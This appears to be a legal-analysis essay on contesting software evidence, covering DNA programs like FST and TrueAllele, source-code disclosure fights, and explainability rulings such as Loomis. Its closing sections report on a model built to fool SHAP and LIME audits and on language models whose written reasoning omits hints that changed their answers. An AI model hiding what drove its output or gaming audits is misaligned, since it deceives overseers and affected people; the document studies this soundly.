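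In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a federal court in northern California considered DNA from the door handle of a rental car. Reginald Elmore was facing trial for a 2008 double murder. In 2012 a laboratory found DNA from at least five people on the swab. In 2018, at the government's request, the laboratory tested it again with a newer kit and counted four people. It then ran a program called Bullet, whose result strongly supported Elmore as a contributor.

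According to the *Williams* opinion, the laboratory's validation tests undercounted the contributors to every mixture it knew came from five people. The contributors shared alleles, so no location on the DNA could show more than eight, the maximum for four people. The opinion also cites a 2018 study in which analysts undercounted 64% of five-person mixtures and all six-person mixtures, each time concluding that there were four contributors. The judge excluded the result because of doubts about the number of contributors, the small amount of DNA and the laboratory's lack of validation for larger mixtures.

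The same problem arose in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), in southern California. Prosecutors charged Francisco Ortiz with possessing a gun as a convicted felon and planned to prove it with a STRmix analysis of DNA from the weapon. The San Diego police laboratory's analyst put the number of contributors at five, which Criminal Legal News describes as a "judgment call". Ortiz's lawyers argued that there were probably at least six and that nobody had properly validated STRmix for that many. The judge excluded the analysis after hearing three days of evidence, including testimony from the analyst and the defence expert, Dan Krane, according to the *Order Granting Motion to Exclude DNA Evidence*.

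Other laboratories had tested STRmix on six-person mixtures by then, but their results could not establish how well San Diego's equipment and analysts would perform. *Ortiz* also shows a weakness in relying on a validated range. Whether a sample falls within the range depends on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors, so counting one person too many may leave the analyst with no result to report. This is a reason to have a second analyst estimate the number without knowing the range's upper limit.

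Jin and colleagues report two more federal decisions. In *United States v. Johnston*, the court excluded results because the sample fell outside the limits of the laboratory's own validation. In *United States v. Lewis*, the court weighed similar considerations and admitted some DNA results but not others. The *Lewis* approach seems right, because a program can be reliable on one swab and untested on another from the same investigation. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California cited *Ortiz* and *Williams* when it warned that DNA evidence may be unreliable without proper validation.

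If software has been tested only on DNA mixtures from up to five people, nobody can tell jurors how much to allow for a sixth. A prosecutor could argue that performance declines gradually and that jurors can allow for a small step beyond the tests. The decline may well be gradual, but Rule 702 puts the burden of showing reliability on the party offering the evidence. Tests also need to cover combinations of conditions. A laboratory may have tested four-person mixtures with plenty of DNA and two-person mixtures with very little, and still know nothing about how the software performs on four-person mixtures with very little.

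For voices as much as for DNA, a method's accuracy in general does not establish its accuracy on a particular sample. Suppose the voice matcher's developers improve on their first test and run 3,000 same-speaker pairs without a false positive, but only 30 of those pairs come from hoarse speakers using cheap headsets. They can claim a false positive rate below about 0.1% for the mixture of voices they tested. For a candidate who was hoarse on exam day, the rate could still be almost 10%, because only 30 of the trials are relevant.

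## Giving the accused access to the code and the data

The interpreters' body could send the candidate a summary of the developers' validation study, but she would have to take it on trust. To find out whether the program made a mistake on her recordings, her expert needs disclosure, which means the other side hands over the code, data and records behind a finding. Courts disagree about how much of this material an accused person can have, especially when a private company owns the program.

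### What to ask for

| Item | What it could reveal in the interpreters' case |
|---|---|
| Original recordings and converted files | Mislabelled audio, missing words, damage from the noise filter |
| Exact version of the program | Whether the developers tested this version or an older one |
| Settings and intermediate results | Whether someone changed the threshold or discarded part of the recording |
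| Source code (the instructions the programmers wrote) | Undocumented steps, and mistakes in carrying out the documented ones |
| Change logs and error reports | Faults the developers already know about, and when each appeared |
| Full test results, including failures | How often the program flagged honest speakers like her |
| A working copy and a licence to run it | How she scores against fresh recordings of herself |

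The working copy may be the most useful item for the money. Her expert could record her twenty times, with and without a sore throat, and count how many recordings score below 50. This doesn't require reading any code. But testers only learn about the inputs they think to try, and a program may treat one unusual kind of input quite differently. The source code can show them which inputs to test, but it is slow to read, and code with no errors can still carry out a bad method.

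### The hidden step in New York's DNA program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to compute likelihood ratios from DNA mixtures. It began using the program in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately for maintenance, and brought back a modified version in June. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues) describes one of the modifications. A new function added up the frequencies of the detected alleles at each of the 15 DNA locations that FST normally used. If the total for a location reached 97% in any of four reference populations, the program left that location out of its calculation. The program gave the user no notice of this, and the office did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST.

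A location left out in this way may contain evidence that favours the defendant. Suppose 14 locations give a combined likelihood ratio of 200 and the fifteenth gives 0.2, because its alleles fit a stranger better than the defendant. All 15 give 200 × 0.2 = 40. On the office's verbal scale, 40 is "moderate" support for the prosecution's hypothesis and 200 is "strong".

For years the office refused to let defence experts review the code, even under a court order to keep it confidential. Defence lawyers and student interns built their own copy of FST and ran it on the office's validation data. One of the lawyers recalls, in an account from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, that the copy often matched FST's answers but sometimes did not, and that the team could not tell which program was wrong. In June 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the office to give the defence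 its code. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then found the function.

Matthews and colleagues later ran FST with the function switched on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the office's validation study. The function removed data from 104 of them, or 24%. When a mixture was compared with people who had not contributed to it, the function skewed the results towards wrongly including them. An official had sworn in 2017 that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program".

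Several of these researchers had worked for defendants, but anyone can repeat their test because the FST code is now public. They found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage the accused. The function could also work in a defendant's favour. In three-person mixtures, dropping a location helps the accused on average if it shows six different alleles and hurts them on average if it shows five. The study establishes that the laboratory changed its calculation without telling the people who had to judge it, but because the effect varies, it does not establish how many of the roughly 1,350 investigations that used FST went wrong.

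### Chubbs and the trade-secret privilege

The longest court dispute has been over TrueAllele, DNA-analysis software sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old girl in Long Beach, California, after a laboratory matched his DNA to a sample from her body. The laboratory estimated that about one African American in 10,000 would match. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, which reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the source code to find out why the two figures differed so much.

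The trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code because Chubbs could not otherwise properly cross-examine Mark Perlin, who created the program and owned the company. When the prosecution refused to hand over the code, the judge excluded the program's results. The California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless this would conceal a fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and the court held that Chubbs had not shown a specific need for the code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that the court relied on published descriptions of the method, and on validation studies and testimony that came largely from Perlin.

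Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, according to slides from Cybergenetics (2022). The slides also compare nine ways of analysing his DNA data. A simple method gave about 10,000, similar to the first laboratory's result. STRmix gave about 25 quadrillion, roughly 66 times less than TrueAllele. The gap that troubled Chubbs's lawyer therefore seems to come mostly from newer methods using more of the data, and running rival programs was probably a better way to explain it than reading code. But the company chose which results to present, and agreement between programs does not prove that any of them is free of mistakes. The court's reliance on published descriptions looks weaker since the discovery in New York, because FST's published description did not mention the hidden function.

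California courts again refused access in 2018, when an appeal court told the trial judge to deny a defendant the STRmix program, its source code and its developer's internal validation studies. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) summarises the appeal, which concerned DNA from the inside of a pair of gloves.

### What persuaded the court in Pickett

Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. At a hearing on whether the program met the *Frye* test, Perlin testified for two days. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, but the trial judge refused. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

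The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 checked whether the code correctly carried out the method, and a group supporting Pickett pointed out that all of them predated the version used in his case. The prosecution also cited eighteen courts that had refused to order an independent review of the code. The Appellate Division called this line of authority a "house of cards". It found that later courts had relied heavily on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which rested on two studies co-written by Perlin and did not mention his role.

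A New Jersey defendant who wants such code must show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, whether a court order can protect the company's property, and any other unusual circumstances. Pickett's lawyers asked for the exact version, its outside software components, development records, error reports, and the data behind the validation studies, including any false positives. Adams explained why he would need to run the code as well as read it.

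To show a rational basis, the court pointed to errors in FST and STRmix. FST supports the decision much better than STRmix does. The court acknowledged that testing had first revealed the STRmix errors, and STRmix (2021) later complained that some of the briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly. A fault in one company's program is poor evidence of a fault in another's, but if the defence had to identify a fault in TrueAllele before seeing its code, hardly anyone could succeed. The sub-postmasters had the same problem with Horizon's error logs.

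### Breath tests and face searches

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, to disclose its source code for independent review. The reviewers found several faults, including one that could distort the result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court learned from the review which results to distrust. It required a correction and set further conditions, but held the machine reliable enough for use in prosecutions.

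In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's Appellate Division extended the reasoning to facial recognition. After a robbery in West New York, New Jersey, detectives sent a camera image to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph. His lawyers asked for details such as the program's name and error rates, any changes an analyst had made to the image, and the other faces the search had returned. The court ruled that he was entitled to information about how the program worked and which database it had searched.

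Arteaga needed this information even though the prosecution could call the witnesses at trial without mentioning the search. The search had determined whose photograph they saw, and leads from similar searches have contributed to wrongful arrests elsewhere. The list of other candidates could also have pointed to a different suspect, which the source code could not have done.

### Whether a protective order is enough

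A protective order is a court order that limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. Perlin argued that Cybergenetics needed more protection than this because at least ten other groups had developed similar software and a competitor could profit from the code. He also thought disclosure would achieve little. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and he estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

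The company nevertheless offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code on a supervised computer and take handwritten notes, but not run it. Any breach would trigger an automatic payment of $1 million, and the defence would have to buy $3 million of insurance cover. The Appellate Division cited Perlin's own estimate in reasoning that nobody could usefully review so much code by looking at it and taking notes. It compared the company's terms with a model order for patent cases from the federal court in northern California, where technology companies often have to show each other their code. The model order allows experts to print portions of the code and contains no financial penalty. Pickett's lawyers proposed barring anyone with a stake in competing software from seeing the code, with civil and criminal sanctions for violations.

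Companies have some reason to worry. The defence first received the FST code under a protective order, but Caproni later unsealed it at the request of journalists, who published it online. A judge might treat a commercial product differently, since FST belonged to a public laboratory that was replacing it, but the company cannot be sure. Each new defendant with a different expert also increases the risk of a leak.

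A court can let the company keep its secret but bar the accuser from using the result. Cen and colleagues describe how the Houston school district used a secret scoring system to decide which teachers to dismiss. Even with special access to the code, the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, partly because each one depended on data about other teachers and pupils. The federal judge declined to order disclosure of the trade secrets and said that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. Barring the result seems a reasonable default in criminal cases too, because a company can choose whether to sell to the police, but a defendant has no say in which program they use.

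### Refusals in 21 of 24 cases

New Jersey's approach is still rare. TrueAllele has been the subject of admissibility hearings in more than fifty criminal cases, and Cen and colleagues identified 24 in which the defence sought its source code. Judges refused to order disclosure in 21 of those. The three exceptions were *Pickett*, the federal case *Ellis* and the Virginia case *Watson*.

Judges usually refused access whichever test of admissibility applied, turning down 12 of 13 requests under *Frye* and three of four under *Daubert*. The other seven cases came from Georgia and Virginia, which have their own tests. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference, but four *Daubert* cases are too few to be confident of this. Defence lawyers may find it more useful that, as the paper also observes, the three successful requests are among the more recent ones, and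 in all three the defence cited mistakes that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

The researchers also studied disputes over secret software in housing, employment, copyright, immigration and public benefits. They started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and used AI-assisted legal search. They coded 13 cases or groups of cases for ten recurring issues. Many disclosure orders never appear in published opinions, so the sample shows how the arguments work but not how often each succeeds.

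Owners of software tended to argue either that the other side had not shown why it needed access, or that disclosure would reveal secrets, invade privacy or cost too much. Cen and colleagues call the resulting trap, where a person needs the material to show why she needs it, the "privatization of proof". They list seven things that the owner of a system usually has and its challenger usually lacks:

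- the model itself, or a way to run it
- the data used to build and test it
- documents explaining its design
- logs of how people have used it
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, such as the software tools needed to run large tests

A dispute in Michigan shows why access to code alone may not be enough. From 2013 to 2015, a state system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud with no human involved in the decisions. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. When claimants sued the contractors, the court rejected trade-secret and privacy arguments and ordered the release of internal records. But the state agency proposed printing claimants' records screen by screen and scanning the pages, although the contractors' lawyers said a single database query could extract them. Some contractors' mailboxes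 had disappeared, a few of them after the duty to preserve them began. The judge also barred the claimants' expert on algorithms from testifying because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing his opinions.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and their proposed test for judges builds on this idea. For instance, a company that won't release its code might provide a working copy of the program, with documentation and enough computing power to test it thoroughly.

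1. **Compare what each side has.** The judge goes through the seven kinds of access. The request fails if the person making it can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. **Compare benefit with risk.** The judge sets a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its benefit divided by its risk is at least as high as the same ratio for the baseline. Benefit means what the person would have to spend to obtain equivalent access herself. Risk means what the owner could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.
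3. **Consider alternatives.** The owner may offer something else if it would serve the same purpose and keep the ratio at least as high. It may also accept an adverse inference, which allows the tribunal to assume that the withheld material would have hurt its case.

The test suits people who bring claims better than people who defend themselves, because a defendant has no legal claim to serve as the baseline. The judge could instead use as the baseline the least access needed to check whether the program was wrong in the defendant's case. Suppose the interpreters' candidate could check this with a working copy, with a benefit of $50,000 and a risk of $5,000, a ratio of 10. If the source code had a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $400,000, its ratio would be only 5 and the judge would refuse it, even though the code might be the only way to find a hidden step like the one in FST. Judges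 would also struggle to estimate any of these amounts reliably. The first and third steps are more practical because they make both sides discuss what the evidence is for and which kinds of access would be enough.

### Why the right to confront witnesses rarely reaches machines

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to confront "the witnesses against him". Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a testimonial statement (roughly, one made to serve as evidence) if the defendant has had no chance to cross-examine the person who made it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to laboratory analysts' certificates in 2009. In 2011 it held that prosecutors could not have a colleague testify in an analyst's place if the colleague had neither performed nor observed the test.

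Courts have mostly treated a machine's own output differently, because they regard only people as witnesses. The hearsay rule has a similar gap, as the Google Earth marker case showed. Furman thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output either.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court closed a gap in the accused's right to question forensic analysts. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs for the prosecution of Jason Smith had left the laboratory, so another analyst read her notes and report and gave the jury his "independent opinion". Many courts had allowed such testimony on the theory that the notes merely explained the expert's opinion. The Court held that if the notes support the opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is using them as evidence that their contents are true. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

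*Smith* matters for software because people make choices before and after the software runs. If an absent phonetician had chosen which parts of the candidate's recordings to compare, and a court considered her notes testimonial, a substitute could no longer simply repeat them to support his own conclusion. But *Smith* does not make the score of 41 a witness's statement, and an expert can probably still give their own opinion based on raw output.

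In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that the defendant could exercise his right to confrontation by questioning Perlin, without access to the TrueAllele code. The majority stressed human analysts' role in setting up the program and reviewing its results. Cen and colleagues recount that a concurring judge objected, quoting Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't". Cross-examination can test what Perlin knows and how he explains it, but it cannot uncover a programming mistake he has never noticed. To find such mistakes, American defendants have to rely mainly on rules about disclosure, reliability and fair trials. *Pickett* rested on these rules and did not decide the question of confrontation at trial.

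### Whether the defence could challenge the data

European courts ask whether the trial as a whole was fair, including whether the accused could effectively challenge the evidence. They put less emphasis on whether a machine counts as a witness.

Turkish intelligence officers obtained data from a server used by ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Prosecutors treated people listed as ByLock users as members of the movement that the government blames for the attempted coup of 2016. In 2017, a court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, mainly on the evidence that he had used ByLock. He did not receive the raw data about himself, and the Turkish courts neither arranged the independent examination he requested nor explained why not. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that his trial had been unfair. It accepted that a state may sometimes have good reasons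 to withhold data, but held that the courts must then give the defence another real opportunity to test the evidence.

Mistakes in such data did occur. In December 2017 Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that other apps had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. The European Court did not rule that ByLock data was false or that courts could never use it. It found a separate violation because the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime. A Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again at his retrial in 2024.

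The EU Court of Justice's EncroChat judgment of April 2024 (case C-670/22) concerned evidence obtained by a secret method. French police had broken into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and France kept the technique secret for reasons of national defence. German prosecutors asked for the messages of users in Germany. The Court held that they could request evidence the French authorities already had, even though nobody could check its integrity at that stage. At trial, however, a criminal court must disregard evidence if the accused cannot "comment effectively" on it and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

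This can be a stronger remedy than telling judges to give the evidence less weight. But the Court did not say exactly what effective comment requires. A defendant who receives his own messages can dispute what they mean, but without information about how the police collected them, he may be unable to show that some are missing or belong to someone else.

### Speed cameras that discard their raw data

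German courts have had to decide how to treat speed camera readings when the raw data no longer exists. They normally accept a reading from an officially approved camera after deducting a small tolerance, unless the driver can point to a specific sign of error. The driver may need the machine's records to find such a sign, a problem that also arises under the English presumption that computers work.

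In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver can in principle demand relevant measurement data that the authorities have, even if it is not in the case file. The driver has to ask in good time and explain how the data relates to the alleged offence. An expert can then recalculate the speed from the camera's raw readings of distance and time.

Some speed cameras calculate a driver's speed and then delete the readings they used. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland ruled that the state's courts could not convict a driver on the result from such a camera, because the driver had no effective way to check it. The constitutional court of Rhineland-Palatinate disagreed in 2022 and found no duty to store the data. In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints from drivers who wanted such a duty. It held that they had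 not adequately shown why a right to see existing data should also oblige the state to create or keep it.

The best argument against a duty to store raw data is that Germany's national measurement institute tests each camera model before the police can use it, so drivers have less need to check individual readings. But model testing cannot show whether a badly aligned camera or a lorry reflecting the signal distorted a particular reading. The federal rulings also give manufacturers an awkward incentive to build cameras that delete raw data, because drivers can use stored data to challenge a reading.

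## Whether the result must be explainable

The interpreter's expert may be unable to tell the panel why the candidate scored 41, even with the voice-matching program's code and a working copy. The program stores what it learned from its sample recordings as a very long list of numbers. The code shows how the program combines those numbers, but nobody can point to the line that deals with her vowels. Tribunals disagree about whether they can rely on such a result, partly because people use "explanation" to mean several things.

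### Four things people call an explanation

Suppose a council uses a program to score housing benefit claims for fraud and pursues any claim that reaches 60 points. Every claim starts with 10 points. The program adds 30 for four addresses in two years, 25 for a bank account shared with another claimant, and 12 for paying rent in cash. One woman's claim has all three features, so it scores 77, and the council accuses her of fraud.

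| Explanation | What the council could tell her |
|---|---|
| How the method works in general | The program adds points for features that often appeared in past fraud cases. |
| Which inputs drove this result | Her addresses added 30 points, the shared account 25 and the cash rent 12. |
| What change of input would have altered it | Without the shared account she would have scored 52, below the threshold. Without the cash rent she would have scored 65, still above it. |
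| Why a person relied on it | An official read her file, saw no innocent reason for the shared account and decided to accuse her. |

The general description is the same for every claimant, so it does little to help her respond. The breakdown of her points shows her which facts to answer. If she manages the account for her disabled brother, who also claims benefits, she can prove it. The statement of what would have altered the result, often called a counterfactual, shows her that this is worth proving and that disputing the cash rent alone would not help. The official's reasons matter because a person made the accusation, but they do not explain the score. An official who writes only that "the system rated her high risk" has given no reason beyond the score.

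### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending on three scales of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

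Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this stopped him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. Loomis could see his scores and check the report's 21 questions and answers, one of which recorded 12 previous arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

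Loomis therefore had a general description and some of his inputs, but no breakdown and no counterfactual. If the figure of 12 arrests had been wrong, he could have corrected it without learning whether the correction mattered. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis said the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court allowed either use because it thought taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

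Cen and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a single person's inputs and score whether the result reflects his own conduct, a group average, or a mismatch between him and the people in the comparison sample. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence.

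The court attached conditions to the use of COMPAS. Every report containing the scores must warn the judge that:

- the weighting of the factors is secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- its developer did not design it for sentencing

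Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The warnings seem a weaker safeguard than these rules, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still cannot tell how much to discount the score.

*Loomis* provides little support for using a secret score to prove wrongdoing. Loomis had already pleaded guilty to the two charges. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court concluded that the scores had received little or no weight. The court also declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

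### Air passengers and a ten-euro phone contract

EU law requires airlines to send passenger data to national units, which compare it with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review.

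The Court also objected that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Officials must review every match individually before acting on it, and the Court feared that this review would be pointless if the match could not be explained. The review is important because the screening produces a fairly substantial number of false positives, as the Court accepted. A passenger who could not learn the reason for a match might also be unable to show a court that the system had discriminated.

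Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but they do not necessarily have a right to see the criteria at the administrative stage. The judge who hears the case must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same opportunity unless state security is at risk.

The scope of the ban on self-learning systems is debatable. Developers often train a model once and leave it fixed until the next update, so a government could argue that the model's criteria are pre-determined. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a scholarly comment on the judgment, reads the passage as a limit on developing the criteria with self-learning algorithms, which could cover fixed models too. That reading fits the Court's concern about opacity better, because a fixed model can be just as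 hard to understand as one that keeps learning. However, the judgment concerns screening and sets no general rule about what a criminal court may admit at trial.

The same court discussed explanations in more detail in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that certain data about her had received "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

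The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company cannot meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between the favourable score it had sent her and the assessment behind the refusal.

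An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. A short explanation would help CK understand the decision, and the expert's list would help her check whether that explanation was true. She might well need both, because the agency's earlier information seemed to contradict the result. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

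The GDPR right might apply to the interpreters' professional body's candidate even if the body objects that a human panel makes the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The right does not extend to police investigations, which come under a separate EU directive.

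### The argument for a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that American criminal courts should require more than *Loomis* did. They call a model a "black box" if it is too complex for people to understand or if someone conceals how it works. A glass box is a model that people can follow, like the council's list of points.

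1. Criminal defendants have constitutional rights to contest the evidence against them, and they cannot do so properly if nobody can understand it.
2. Developers can build AI for criminal justice that people do understand.
3. These models are at least as accurate as black boxes.
4. The government therefore gives up nothing by using them, and it has no credible interest in keeping a black box.

Garrett and Rudin conclude that the government should bear a heavy burden if it wants to use a black box. They propose a presumption in favour of glass boxes that strong evidence could overcome, rather than an absolute ban on black boxes.

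Most of the dispute is about accuracy. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), the pair cite research showing that black boxes do not outperform simpler models in criminal law settings. The evidence is good for risk scores. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It correctly predicted whether people in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. (Neither figure would justify much confidence in a prediction about one person.)

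The evidence that explainable systems can be as accurate as opaque ones is weaker for face and voice matching. A risk score starts from meaningful facts, such as age, and a face matcher from millions of pixels. The most accurate face matchers are large neural networks. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show which parts of a picture resemble parts of known examples, but their success with birds and cars does not establish how well they would work on blurred faces from a shop camera. In their *Letter to White House*, Garrett and Rudin say that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency. That is plausible for a fraud score, but they would need to show it separately for face matching.

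### The argument from measured accuracy

People who would accept a black box argue that a tribunal needs to know whether the result is right, and that tests on known cases measure how often it is. Courts also accept many instruments that jurors do not understand. Furman reports that some commenters on Rule 707 thought unbiased validation tests could prove a system reliable without an expert to explain it. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes two further objections to transparency rules, both from Levey and Hagemann. They argue that the rules would undermine trade secrets and competition, and that they cannot work for machine learning because every such system is a black box. Garrett and Rudin dispute the premise that every such system is a black box.

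Fingerprint comparison, which PCAST accepted based on black-box studies, is the best precedent for relying on measured accuracy. Breath-test machines are a weaker precedent because engineers understand the chemistry and physics involved, so they can predict what might cause a false reading, such as alcohol left in the mouth. Nobody can reliably list such problems in advance for a neural network.

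This matters because an error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose candidates for the interpreters' exam register with one model of headset and sit the exam with another, and the voice matcher reacts partly to the change of microphone. The developers could run 3,000 tests with a single headset and never notice. An accurate breakdown of a candidate's score might reveal the problem. Tests with mixed headsets would also reveal it, but only if someone thought to run them.

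An explanation cannot replace testing, however. The council's fraud program is completely transparent, but nobody knows how many people with 77 points have committed fraud, and moving house often may be a sign of poverty rather than fraud. If a black-box program has a low error rate on cases very similar to the one before the tribunal, it seems too strict to exclude its finding merely because nobody can explain it. If the similarity is doubtful, the lack of an explanation is a serious defect, because the tribunal has no other way to tell whether the program went wrong.

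### The compromise in the draft note to Rule 707

Under the May 2026 draft note to Rule 707, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The note compares such a system to a witness who relies on experience and must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. But the party can still show reliability by calling an expert to explain how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

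For the voice matcher, the prosecution could therefore offer a general account of the program and its test results instead of explaining the score of 41. This exchange is sensible given the limits of explanations, provided judges also follow the note's separate advice to ask whether the tests resemble the case. The note does not specify how low the error rate must be. A lenient judge could apply the exception to most programs, because most developers can produce some study with a low error rate.

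The note also attributes the problem to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". That describes most opaque systems poorly, because people set the program's structure and training adjusts the numbers inside it. A prosecutor could argue that a face matcher falls outside the passage because it never programmed itself, so the committee would do better to refer to systems whose results nobody can explain.

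### Explanations that misreport the cause

A party with an opaque system may try to satisfy the judge by adding software that explains each result afterwards. For a face match, this might produce a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. A map with bright patches over the eyes and nose may reveal little about what the system has learned, even though it looks convincing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in image-recognition networks with random ones, and some saliency methods still produced very similar maps, which mostly traced the outlines in the picture. Other methods passed the test, so a court would need to know which one the party had used.

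Feature attributions divide a score among its inputs, as the council's breakdown does. This is straightforward when a program simply adds points, but harder when inputs interact. Suppose a different fraud program gives a claim 50 points if it has a shared account, cash rent or neither, and 80 if it has both. SHAP, a popular attribution method, considers every order in which the inputs could be added and averages the increase that each one causes:

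- If the shared account comes first, it adds 0 and the cash rent then adds 30.
- If the cash rent comes first, it adds 0 and the shared account then adds 30.
- On average, each input receives 15 points.

Without the cash rent, the claimant would have scored 50, below the threshold of 60, but she might conclude from the attribution that she would have scored 65 and still exceeded it. The attribution is correct by its own definition but a poor guide to what would have changed the outcome. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model responds to changes.

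Developers could also deceive these methods. SHAP and a similar tool called LIME work by feeding a model many artificial variations of a case. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that recognised these variations. It predicted reoffending from race when it received data about real defendants, and from an irrelevant factor when it detected artificial data. The explanations usually ranked the irrelevant factor as most important. This was a laboratory demonstration, and it does not show that any vendor has done the same.

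Language models write their own explanations, which can seem more trustworthy because they read like a person's reasons. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed towards an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from about 40% to 90% across the models. Tests published in 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

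Some of the hints indicated which answer the user favoured, and the models acknowledged these only 54% of the time. A council official who asks a language model to assess a claim and adds "I think this one is a fraud" gives it much the same hint. The model might then produce a page of reasons about addresses and bank accounts without mentioning the official's suspicion.

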